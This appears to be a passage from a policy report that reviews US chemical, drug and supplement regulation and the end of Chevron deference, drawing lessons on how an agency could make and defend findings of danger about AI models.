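The court accepted that asbestos kills. It rejected the industry's attacks on the EPA's science, including the claim that the agency should have distinguished between types of fibre. It also let the EPA ban future uses and products that nobody was making when the rule came out. But because "unreasonable" included cost and the remedy had to be the least burdensome, the judges could accept the danger and still reject the rest of the ban. According to Rothschild, the agency never again tried to prohibit a chemical's use under the Act after this defeat, and lawyers long regarded the statute as having little practical effect.

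### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress rewrote the Act in June 2016, with support from both parties. An existing chemical now goes through three steps:

1. The EPA designates the chemical as a high priority, which starts a clock. It has six months to publish the scope of its evaluation and three years to finish, or three and a half with an extension.
2. The evaluation decides whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, "without consideration of costs or non-risk factors", as the EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) describes it. The agency must also consider groups that are more exposed or more vulnerable than the general public.
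3. If the answer is yes, the EPA must propose a rule within one year and complete it within two, subject to limited extensions. The rule has to remove the unreasonable risk. Cost matters here, when the agency chooses between remedies, but it no longer has to pick the least burdensome one.

"Unreasonable risk" therefore stayed in the statute with a different meaning. The EPA also gained the power to order tests without first showing danger, but the substantial-evidence test remained.

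A company can no longer start producing a new chemical just because the EPA has not acted. It must wait for the agency's decision. If the EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, the company may start production. If the EPA finds that the chemical "may" present one, or that it has too little information to judge, the agency must issue an order with restrictions. The EPA can show that a chemical "may present" a risk much more easily than that it "presents" one, and a lack of data now delays the company.

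Congress also told the EPA to restrict, without a risk evaluation, certain toxic substances that persist in the environment and build up in living things. One was decaBDE, a flame retardant. In May 2026 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, sent the decaBDE rule back because the EPA had left some sources unregulated on the ground that exposure was low. This part of the Act does not allow exemptions for low exposure, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey of the programme.

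### The pace since

The EPA completed its first evaluation under the new law, on the solvent methylene chloride, in June 2020. By the end of 2024 it had turned five findings into final rules, on methylene chloride, chrysotile asbestos and three other solvents. Several other chemicals from the first group have waited much longer than the law allows:

| Chemical | Evaluation finished | Final rule due, without extensions | Position in mid-2026 |
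|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Bromopropane (solvent) | August 2020 | August 2022 | Proposed August 2024 |
| HBCD (flame retardant) | September 2020 | September 2022 | No proposal |
| N-methylpyrrolidone (solvent) | December 2020 | December 2022 | Proposed June 2024 |
| Pigment Violet 29 (dye) | January 2021 | January 2023 | Proposed January 2025 |

Beveridge & Diamond counted 14 chemicals for which the EPA had finished an evaluation but still owed a proposed rule. Evaluations were also late. A court-approved settlement required the agency to complete eleven in 2026, but by the end of June it had completed one of them. For seven of the other ten, it had not yet published a full draft, almost six years after deciding what those evaluations would cover.

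The EPA was also slow to review new chemicals. On 1 June 2026 it had 571 notices waiting, down from 584 in January, and it routinely missed the 90-day limit. It had cleared only 13 products that year as "not likely" to be dangerous, and every other review it completed ended in an order and a finding that the chemical "may present" a risk.

### The second asbestos ban

The EPA had planned to evaluate only continuing uses of asbestos and leave out the asbestos already in buildings. After a 2019 court ruling held that it could not exclude these "legacy" uses (EPA, 2021), the agency split the evaluation in two. In March 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos fibre that companies were known to be importing. Chlorine makers were among the last users.

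The new administration nearly reopened the rule. On 16 June 2025 the EPA asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the lawsuits while it reconsidered parts of the ban (Bursick and Hansen, 2025, *EPA to Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*). It dropped the plan three weeks later (E&E News, *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*). Olin, one of the few American companies still using asbestos to make chlorine, left the case in May 2026 to pursue a two-year extension instead (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA's Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*).

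In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, decided on 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the asbestos ban without deciding whether the ban was lawful. It held that no challenger had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court could fix. The chemical associations had written about one sentence on standing in their opening brief and had named no injured member. Future industry challengers will probably avoid this mistake. The steelworkers' union and public health groups, who wanted a stricter rule, also failed to show standing. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that the same court threw out the 1989 ban.

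The rule doesn't cover the asbestos already in buildings. The EPA finished evaluating that asbestos in December 2024, missed the December 2025 deadline to propose a rule for it, and now promises a proposal by June 2027.

### One finding for a chemical, or one for each use

Two months before the asbestos decision, a different panel of the same court had ruled against the EPA on the merits of its methylene chloride rule. Methylene chloride has dozens of uses, including stripping paint. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, the EPA judged 53 uses separately. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the agency found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them and none in the other six. The Biden administration replaced these findings with one for the chemical as a whole, and in 2024 it made single findings the standard procedure.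 The rule still treated uses differently, prohibiting 40 and allowing 13 under strict controls, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026).

Whether the EPA makes one finding for a whole chemical or a separate finding for each use affects how much it has to prove. With a whole-chemical finding, strong evidence about the worst uses is enough to trigger the duty to regulate. With separate findings, the EPA needs evidence for each use, and companies can challenge each finding. A formal finding that a use is safe can also stop states from restricting it. Industry objects that a whole-chemical finding condemns uses that may be harmless, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* opposed such findings in the methylene chloride case. In a similar case about trichloroethylene, another solvent, a group of states argued in August 2026 that the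 EPA was right to regulate the chemical as a whole (California Attorney General, 2026).

In September 2025 the EPA proposed a third version of the procedure since 2016, in *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, the new version would abandon the whole-chemical approach and let the agency leave out uses and exposures it thinks unlikely to matter. It was still a proposal in mid-2026.

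The proposal would also let the EPA take workers' protective equipment into account, whereas the 2024 procedure forbids the agency from assuming that they wear it. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene* reports that the EPA intends to regulate 11 uses of butadiene to protect workers, but that its estimates leave out the effect of respirators, which the agency accepts can reduce the risk. If the estimates included respirators, some of those uses might need no rule, even though the chemical and the factories would be the same.

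The Fifth Circuit's September 2026 decision, *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, threw out both the methylene chloride rule and the finding it was based on. Bergeson (2026) reports in *The East Fork Decision* that the judges found errors in how the EPA had assessed the risk, including a failure to use the best available science, and held that the agency may not dismiss contrary information without a robust justification. In 1991 the same court had mostly left the EPA's health science alone and objected to how the agency had considered alternatives and costs. Now that the least-burdensome test is gone, challengers have more reason to attack the finding.

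An AI statute would need to settle the same question in advance. A general-purpose model has far more than 53 uses, so a law that required a finding for each would recreate, inside a single product, the problem OSHA had with its 428 substances. A finding about the whole model would be quicker to make, but the company could point to all the harmless things people do with it.

### Citizens who went to court for a finding

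The Act also lets a court make the finding. Anyone may petition the EPA for a rule and sue if the agency refuses. The judge then hears the evidence afresh and decides whether the risk is unreasonable, instead of reviewing the agency's reasoning. In the 2007 greenhouse gas case, by contrast, the challengers won only an order that the EPA decide the question properly.

In 2016 Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, and others asked the EPA to ban the addition of fluoride to drinking water, mainly because of studies linking fluoride to lower IQ in children. The EPA refused and they sued. Judge Edward Chen in San Francisco held a trial in 2020, then put the case on hold because he wanted to see a research review by the National Toxicology Program, a federal body. He later held a second trial. In September 2024 he found an unreasonable risk at 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level typical of American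 tap water, and ordered the EPA to act. He reasoned that, whatever the exact harmful dose, the margin between it and what people drink was too small. *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case* (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the required proof was a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not.

The Biden administration appealed three days before it left office, and the Trump administration continued the appeal. On 21 May 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned Chen's decision, in a ruling attached to Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). The judges held that Chen had taken over the case by waiting for a report that both sides had agreed to leave out, and by refusing to decide on the first trial's evidence when both asked him to. They did not say whether fluoride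 is dangerous.

Chen must now rule on that evidence alone and reconsider whether the plaintiffs have standing. He can't use the National Toxicology Program's final report, which supplied much of the support for his earlier decision, according to E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*. The plaintiffs' lawyer complained that the court had told the judge to "travel back in time to August 2020". In August 2026 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court for more time to appeal.

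Ten years after the petition, the EPA has no duty to act on fluoride. The petition route does let citizens get around an unwilling agency. But a judge can consider only what the parties bring, and when research is moving quickly, it is hard to hold a fair trial and keep the evidence up to date. A six-year-old record may still be usable for fluoride, but for AI it would describe models that hardly anyone still runs.

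### Where the time went

For asbestos, 45 years passed between the first announcement and the 2024 ban. The EPA took seven years to make its first finding and three more to issue a ban. The court case over that ban took two years. The agency then did not try again for 25 years, and the second ban took almost eight years under the reformed Act.

The remedy test explains only part of the 25-year gap. It required the EPA to analyse every milder option for every product before it could ban anything. But the 1991 judges sent the rule back for more work and suggested that they might accept a ban on asbestos brakes for new cars if the EPA did the missing analysis. The agency chose not to pursue this narrower rule.

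Missing data about exposure to asbestos caused more delay than missing data about its danger, which caused very little. In 1984 the EPA estimated that 768 workers removed and installed asbestos gaskets, but by 1989 it put the number of people working with them at more than 50,000. A finding that depends on how many people are exposed to a hazard needs this kind of number, and companies usually have it. The EPA has been slow to collect such information. By mid-2026 it had issued no test orders since October 2024, and it had postponed until May 2027 the deadline for companies to hand over existing studies on 16 chemicals.

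Lack of capacity fits the delay since 2016 better than the finding or the remedy test, neither of which explains most of it. For the chemicals in the table above, the EPA had already made the finding and no longer had to look for the least burdensome remedy, but it still ran years late. It also misses deadlines for new chemicals, where it needs to show only that a risk may exist. Its authority to charge companies fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and congressional committees were considering cuts to its budget. Changes of government add to the delay, since each new administration has reopened its predecessor's procedure.

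The same shortage of staff and money keeps new chemicals off the market and leaves existing ones on sale. Companies cannot sell the products in the 571 waiting notices until the EPA decides. The EPA found in August 2020 that 1-bromopropane presents an unreasonable risk, but the chemical was still on sale almost six years later.

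## Drugs and supplements: who must prove danger, and how fast

In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) banned thousands of chemicals related to the opioid fentanyl, 39 days after announcing that it intended to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took about ten years to remove ephedra, a herbal stimulant, from American shops.

The rules for ephedrine, the active compound in ephedra, depend on its legal category. In a herbal capsule, it stayed on sale until the FDA could prove it was dangerous. In an asthma tablet, it has to meet the FDA's conditions for medicines. In bulk, it is a raw material for methamphetamine, so the DEA monitors who buys it.

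### Five schedules and eight factors

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs with a risk of abuse into five lists, called schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no "currently accepted medical use" and no accepted safety under medical supervision, according to a Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court. Only approved researchers may handle them. Drugs in Schedules II to V have medical uses and progressively lower risks. Fentanyl, which hospitals use for pain, is in Schedule II, and cough medicines with a little codeine are in Schedule V. Handling any scheduled drug without authorization is a crime, so people can go to prison as a result of a scheduling decision.

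Before the DEA adds a drug or moves it, the agency must weigh eight factors:

- its potential for abuse
- the scientific evidence of its effects on the body
- the state of scientific knowledge about it
- the history and current pattern of abuse
- the scope, duration and significance of that abuse
- the risk to public health
- how far people become dependent on it
- whether it is a direct ingredient of a drug already on the schedules

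None of these requires the kind of number that courts came to expect from OSHA. The U.S. Code does require the DEA to ask the Department of Health and Human Services for an evaluation first, and the department's view binds the DEA on scientific and medical questions. If the department recommends no control, the DEA may not control the drug. Anyone adversely affected by a proposed rule can ask for a formal hearing before a judge inside the agency, and can challenge the final rule in an appeals court.

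The DEA agreed with the health department in all 84 cases that reached a final decision, according to a Government Accountability Office count reported in Hasse (2026), *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*. That is strong evidence that the binding rule works, but the count leaves out cases that stalled before a decision, where a disagreement between the two would most likely end up.

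### Thirty days' notice

Illegal laboratories can invent drugs faster than this procedure can list them. In 1984 Congress therefore let the Attorney General put a substance in Schedule I temporarily when this is necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General has delegated this power to the DEA, which publishes a notice, waits 30 days and issues the order. The DEA considers only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. It must consider the health department's comments but need not follow them.

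An emergency listing originally lasted one year (*U.S. v. Spain*). It now lasts two years, plus up to one more while the DEA completes the ordinary procedure. Nobody can challenge the order directly in court. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement but said that a defendant prosecuted under an emergency order can still challenge it as part of the defence.

The DEA's power to control drugs temporarily doesn't cover those the FDA has approved, so it rarely hurts a company with a lawful product and money for lawyers. The DEA uses the power often. Its *Schedules of Controlled Substances* applied it to bromazolam, a sedative, in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* describes the power's use against an opioid-like compound found in the kratom plant.

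### Banning a family of molecules

Until 2018 the DEA generally listed substances by name, one or several at a time. A chemist could get around a listing for a fentanyl variant by changing a few atoms. Prosecutors could still treat the new molecule as an "analogue" of a controlled drug, but they had to show in each case that it resembled that drug and that the seller meant people to consume it.

The DEA (2017) gave notice on 29 December 2017 that it would control the whole fentanyl family at once, and the order followed on 6 February 2018. It defined the family by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as adding certain groups to its central ring or replacing one ring with another. Any molecule that differs from fentanyl by one or more of these changes is a "fentanyl-related substance" and belongs in Schedule I, unless it is already scheduled by name. Because chemists can combine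 the changes, the family contains thousands of chemicals, including many that nobody has tested.

That made a permanent listing difficult. The ordinary procedure requires evidence on abuse, dependence and medical use, and for many of these molecules there was none. This gap appears to have stopped the DEA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). When the two years ran out on 6 February 2020, Congress extended the order to May 2021, and then several more times. The last extension would have expired on 30 September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*). On 16 July 2025, the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) wrote the DEA's definition into the statute.

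The temporary order had by then lasted almost seven and a half years, and no agency ever made the full set of findings for the family. In 1992 a court had struck down OSHA's rule on 428 substances because the agency could not support each limit separately. The DEA would probably have had the same trouble with a permanent rule, but it kept the family controlled until Congress settled the matter, using a temporary order that courts could not review.

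Critics say that the definition includes molecules that may have no effect on the body and leaves out dangerous opioids with a different structure. Someone could face a mandatory minimum sentence for selling a substance that turns out to be harmless. Rival bills included a fast way to remove harmless members of the family, but the 2025 act does not, so removal has to go through the ordinary procedure. The act did make research easier. A scientist who already has a Schedule I or II registration, and who has federal funding or FDA permission for a drug trial, can start work on another Schedule I drug 30 days after notifying the DEA.

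### Marijuana and the difficulty of leaving Schedule I

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970, after a health official advised keeping it there at least until studies then under way were finished. It remained there after the studies ended. In 1988 the DEA's hearing judge recommended a less restrictive schedule, but the agency's leadership refused, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 1994.

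The obstacle was the phrase "currently accepted medical use", which the DEA read as requiring, among other things, adequate and well-controlled studies proving that the drug works. Schedule I status made such studies hard to carry out, which limited the evidence that could have ended the listing. Meanwhile, most states legalized medical use.

President Biden asked for a review of marijuana's schedule in October 2022. In August 2023 the health department recommended Schedule III, which also holds ketamine and anabolic steroids. It had replaced the DEA's test with two easier requirements: that licensed practitioners have widespread experience of using the drug under state programmes, and that credible science supports at least one of those uses. The department counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorised to recommend marijuana and more than six million registered patients. The Justice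 Department's lawyers concluded in April 2024 that the DEA's test was too narrow, and the formal proposal followed in May. The proposal depended at least as much on the new test as on new evidence.

The hearing on the proposal stalled in January 2025 in a dispute over the DEA's conduct. On 18 December 2025 President Trump ordered the government to speed up the process. The Justice Department (2026) responded in April 2026 by immediately moving FDA-approved medicines containing marijuana, and marijuana sold under state medical licences, to Schedule III. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, pending a new hearing.

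Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made this immediate change using a clause that lets him schedule drugs by order to meet American obligations under an international drug treaty. *Federal marijuana rescheduling arrives*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out that this route bypasses public comment, the request for a health department recommendation, and the usual findings about abuse and medical use. The government therefore changed the status of medical marijuana without making those findings, after more than fifty years of argument over them.

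The hearing on the rest began on 29 June, and the transcripts in DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) cover eleven days. The DEA admitted only opponents of the change as outside parties. According to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*, a DEA lawyer told the judge that the opponents could not use the hearing to attack the new medical-use test. The judge paused the case on 29 September because of the GAO report, which had found gaps in the scheduling process but made no finding about marijuana. In October he refused to reopen the hearing but allowed more briefs, according to *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) by NORML, a group that campaigns for legalization.

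The final briefs were in by 6 November, and the judge had not yet ruled (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). His ruling will only be a recommendation to the head of the DEA, whose decision opponents can challenge in court.

In the meantime, the DEA has to decide which state-licensed businesses qualify. *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries* (Zimmermann, 2026) covered the first approvals in late October. Less than two weeks later, *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections* (Angell, 2026) reported that the agency had turned down applicants in at least six states and Washington, D.C.

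Adding a drug to Schedule I can take 39 days. Marijuana has been there for 56 years, partly because of politics and partly because the procedure makes it easier to add a drug than to move one down. The DEA can provisionally list a drug on little evidence, but anyone who wants a drug moved down needs the full set of findings and has to get through a hearing. Lawmakers who give an AI regulator a quick way to impose a restriction should probably give it a similarly quick way to lift one.

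### Medicines: proof before sale

A lawyer told the Supreme Court in 1973 that, until 1938, the federal government could only seize mislabelled or adulterated medicines and prosecute the sellers. The 1938 law required evidence of safety, but an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. A similar rule later applied to new industrial chemicals under the 1976 Act. Congress ended automatic approval for drugs in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Since then the FDA has had to approve each new drug, and the maker has had to show that it is both safe and effective.

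A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA a plan for human trials, which may begin after 30 days unless the agency stops them. The early trials test mainly for side effects and a workable dose, and the later ones compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company submits all the results, and the FDA aims to decide within about ten months of accepting the application, or six for urgent drugs. The statute requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which here means evidence from adequate and well-controlled trials. Judges use the same phrase for a different test when they review an agency's record.

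The process often takes ten years or more, and most of that is the company's own testing. The company can't sell the drug in the meantime, so it has a strong reason to produce the evidence.

Requiring approval before a drug can be sold also burdens patients. In the 1970s, cancer patients sued for access to laetrile, a substance related to a compound in apricot kernels. An appeals court sent the case to the FDA, whose commissioner found in 1977 that laetrile had no uniform definition. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the approval requirement has no exception for terminally ill patients. Laetrile did not work, but the same rule would apply to an effective drug that had not been approved.

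The FDA can't extend this system to whatever harmful products it chooses. In 2000, the Supreme Court rejected its attempt to do so for cigarettes. Congress would have to pass a law to apply the system to AI, and some of the 2026 bills would do that.

### The one emergency suspension

Trials can miss a rare side effect, so the government also needs a way to withdraw an approved drug. Ordinarily the maker can demand a hearing before the FDA withdraws an approval. Under the statute's one exception, the Secretary of the health department can suspend the approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards if the Secretary finds "an imminent hazard to the public health". The Secretary can't delegate this power. According to the James Lind Library's *The Trials and Tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program*, a history of a large diabetes trial, Secretaries have used this power to remove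 only one drug, phenformin.

Phenformin lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes but could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. The diabetes trial had stopped using the drug because of its ill effects. An FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended removing it from the market in October 1976, and in April 1977 a consumer group, the Health Research Group, petitioned the Secretary. The FDA held a public hearing in May and began the ordinary withdrawal procedure. On 25 July, 94 days after the petition, the Secretary suspended the approval and gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments.

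Seven doctors and six of their patients sued. Judge Corcoran, in *Memorandum and Order*, went through the estimates on which the Secretary had relied:

| Estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of lactic acidosis per 1,000 users per year | 0.25 | 4 |
| Deaths per 1,000 users per year | 0.125 | 2 |
| Deaths per month, all users | 4 | 60 |
| Deaths while the ordinary procedure ran its course | 10 | 700 |

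The high estimate of cases is 16 times the low one, and the high estimate of deaths during the procedure is 70 times the low one. The Secretary did not have to choose a figure within these ranges, because even four avoidable deaths a month were too many when patients had alternatives.

The doctors argued that "imminent" meant a sudden crisis, and that data that had been available for years could not prove one. Corcoran disagreed and, borrowing from pesticide cases, held that it was enough to show a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced" before the ordinary procedure could realistically end. Under this test, imminence depends on how long the procedure takes, so a danger that would be tolerable during a two-month process can be imminent during a two-year one. The FDA had expected the ordinary procedure to take six to twelve months, but it did not formally withdraw the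 approval until November 1978, almost sixteen months after the suspension.

The decision became a benchmark. In the 1980s Secretary Margaret Heckler considered suspending phenylbutazone, an anti-inflammatory drug that could cause fatal blood disorders. She compared its death rate with phenformin's, according to the trade newsletter The Pink Sheet (*Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*). Phenylbutazone's rate was below the range found unacceptable in 1977, so she asked for new warnings on the label instead.

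The FDA can often get a drug off the market without a suspension, so the power's single use doesn't by itself show that it has failed. In 2005 the agency asked Pfizer to stop selling the painkiller Bextra, and Pfizer complied. A company that refuses risks a suspension and lawsuits from injured patients. Still, a power that only a cabinet secretary can use is bound to be used rarely. The DEA's emergency power belongs to officials who handle drug listings every day, and they use it routinely.

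### Ephedra

Americans can sell most dietary supplements without approval. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, the FDA can remove one if it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label suggests. The government must prove every element, and the judge in an enforcement case decides the question without deferring to the agency. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can declare a supplement an imminent hazard, but did not do so for ephedra.

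Companies sold ephedra for weight loss and energy, usually with caffeine. Ephedra speeds up the heart and raises blood pressure. The FDA began receiving reports of heart attacks, strokes and seizures in the early 1990s. In June 1997, after more than 800 reports of harm, the agency proposed limiting ephedrine compounds to 8 milligrams per serving and 24 per day, for no more than seven days.

In 1999 the GAO examined the FDA's proposed limits. It agreed that the reports of harm were a reason for concern, but found that the FDA had based the serving limit on only 13 of them. Supplement users differ in health, dose and what else they take, and voluntary reports may omit all of this. The FDA withdrew the limits in 2000. Meanwhile, companies had no duty to pass complaints on to the FDA. Metabolife, a leading seller, disclosed more than 13,000 in 2002, years after telling the FDA that it had none.

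In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, died of heatstroke during training after taking ephedra. The same month the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a government-commissioned review of ephedra. In the clinical trials, which covered a few months of use, people taking ephedra lost about two pounds a month more than people on a placebo, and had two to three times the risk of heart palpitations and psychiatric and stomach symptoms. RAND also went through more than 16,000 reports of harm and found only two deaths after ephedra use in which the records were good enough to rule out other causes.

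By then the FDA had linked ephedra to 155 deaths. The gap between 155 and 2 comes from the quality of the records, so neither figure is a good estimate of how many people ephedra killed. If the statute had required proof of individual deaths, the FDA might well have lost. Instead, it argued that ephedrine raises blood pressure and strains the heart, which will harm some people with heart disease, many of whom don't know they have it. The only well-supported benefit was a small, short-term weight loss. The FDA concluded that the risk was unreasonable at any dose, and its ban took effect on 12 April 2004.

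Nutraceutical, which sold a low-dose product, challenged the ban in federal court in Utah. In 2005 the trial judge ruled that weighing risks against benefits wrongly made the seller prove a benefit, and that the FDA had no adequate evidence about doses of 10 milligrams a day or less. In August 2006 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Utah and neighbouring states, reversed her decision. It held that deciding whether a risk is "unreasonable" requires weighing it against benefits, and that the FDA had shown by a preponderance of the evidence that no dose was acceptable.

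Weighing risks against benefits had helped keep asbestos legal, but it supported the ban on ephedra, which had so little benefit. A general-purpose AI model would be much closer to asbestos, since its users could show large benefits. An agency could more easily justify a narrower finding, for example that one risky ability adds little for ordinary users.

Four months after the ruling, Congress passed a law requiring supplement makers to report serious harms to the FDA.

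### What moves speed

| Case | What the government had to show | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl family | Imminent hazard, for a temporary order | Notice, December 2017 | Order, February 2018 | 39 days |
| Phenformin | Likely serious harm before the ordinary procedure could end | Petition, April 1977 | Suspension, July 1977 | 94 days |
| Ephedra | Unreasonable risk, on every element | First proposal, June 1997 | Ban in force, April 2004 | Almost 7 years |
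| Marijuana outside medical programmes | Full findings, to loosen control | Health recommendation, August 2023 | No decision by early November 2026 | Over 3 years |

The burden of proof explains much of the difference between the phenformin and ephedra cases. Both products were legal and widely used, and estimates of the deaths they caused were very uncertain. This uncertainty counted against phenformin because a drug's maker must keep showing that it is safe. Phenformin's manufacturers had also given the FDA data on its use. The same uncertainty protected ephedra, and the companies selling it kept the complaints they received to themselves.

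Phenformin is a better guide to AI than fentanyl because an AI developer, unlike an illegal laboratory, would sue, and it would have paying customers on its side. The 1977 order survived because the Secretary could point to alternatives, gave patients time to switch and kept a restricted supply for the few who needed the drug. An emergency order against an AI model would be easier to defend if it did the same, for instance by switching off one ability or limiting who has access.

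Courts and legislators accept weaker evidence for a provisional order because it will end. But an expiry date alone doesn't make anyone gather the missing evidence. Congress kept renewing the fentanyl order, and many of the molecules were still untested when Congress made the ban permanent. Two years is also a long time for an AI model. A provisional order on a model would work better if it required the developer to run specified tests before the order expired, and lapsed if the agency didn't act on the results.

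A finding of danger that covers a whole class of drugs also covers new variants, but someone has to define the class. The DEA defined it by chemical structure, which a laboratory can determine directly from a sample. A 2019 bill would instead have listed every drug that activates the same brain receptor as morphine. That definition is closer to the danger, but officials would have to test each molecule to know whether it was covered. AI regulators face the same choice. A compute threshold, like chemical structure, is easy to check. A class defined by ability, such as planning a cyberattack without help, would be more accurate, but someone would have to test every new model to know which rules applied to it.

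## The 2024 ruling on judicial deference: what courts still leave to agencies

OSHA lost the benzene case in 1980 largely because of how judges read one word, "safe". Four years later the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on unclear wording, a rule it abandoned in 2024. To make a finding of danger, an agency has to interpret the test in the statute, which is a legal question, and then decide whether the evidence meets it, which is a factual one. Courts now decide the legal question without deferring to the agency, but they still mostly leave the factual one to it.

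### Chevron's two steps and the herring boats

The 1984 rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a dispute over the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The EPA had let states treat a whole factory as one source, so a company could add a polluting boiler without a strict review if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's reading using a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly answered the precise question, and if so applied that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any "permissible" reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. An agency could later switch to another permissible reading and get the same deference. Courts cited the decision more than 18,000 times over the next forty years, according to Craig's *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*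 (2025).

The case that ended *Chevron* was about a federal law that lets the government require fishing boats to carry observers who collect data on fish stocks. The law makes foreign vessels, boats in certain quota programmes and boats in the North Pacific fishery pay for their observers, but it has no such provision for Atlantic herring boats. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service nevertheless issued a rule requiring herring boats to pay for some observers, at up to $710 a day. The agency estimated that this could cut an owner's annual returns by up to 20 percent.

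Several family businesses sued and lost in two appeals courts. One court saw "some question" about what Congress had wanted and deferred to the agency. The other didn't explain which of the two steps it had used.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six Supreme Court justices overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". The same section sets lenient tests for an agency's factual findings and policy choices, but not for its reading of the law. Roberts also thought that unclear wording is often an accident, so judges shouldn't treat it as a sign that Congress wanted the agency to decide. The Court sent the cases back without deciding whether fishing boats had to pay for the observers they carried.

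Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that many unclear words in laws raise technical questions that judges are badly placed to answer. For example, she asked when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a law on biological medicines. At oral argument she had also used the example of AI, saying that Congress could hardly see a week ahead on the subject, so any AI law would have gaps.

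*Loper Bright* left agencies considerable power. Courts must still review their factual findings and policy choices deferentially. Congress can also explicitly delegate a decision to an agency. Judges then determine the limits of that power and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. Roberts's examples include a law on nuclear plants that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define the term. Another law tells the EPA to limit water pollution whenever, "in the judgment of" its Administrator, discharges would interfere with water quality. That judgment is a threshold finding, and the phrase is close to "in his judgment" in the Clean Air Act's endangerment sentence.

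### One sentence of AI law, divided between judge and agency

Suppose Congress passed this law: "The Administrator shall restrict the release of any frontier model, as the Administrator defines that term by rule, that in the Administrator's judgment may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public safety."

| Words | Question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| "frontier model, as the Administrator defines that term" | Which models does the law cover? | The agency, within reason |
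| "endanger public safety" | Does this include loss of control, meaning a model that its developer can no longer direct or shut down? | The court |
| "may reasonably be anticipated" | Can the agency act before anyone is hurt? | The court |
| "in the Administrator's judgment" | How likely is the harm, and how bad would it be? | The agency, under lenient review |
| "restrict the release" | Can the agency stop the company from using the model internally? | The court |

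Under *Chevron*, the agency would probably have won the argument over loss of control once a judge agreed that "endanger public safety" was unclear. Now the judge must decide which reading is best. A company could argue that the phrase covers only ordinary accidents and crimes. The agency could answer that a system nobody can shut down would threaten public safety in any ordinary sense. The agency seems to have the better argument, but if it lost, even strong evidence about loss of control would not help it.

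Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), judges may still treat an agency's reading of a statute as informed guidance, and they give it more weight if the agency reasoned thoroughly and has been consistent over time. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reported that appeals courts disagree about how much weight to give these readings. An AI agency would therefore benefit from publishing its reading of "endanger" early and keeping to it.

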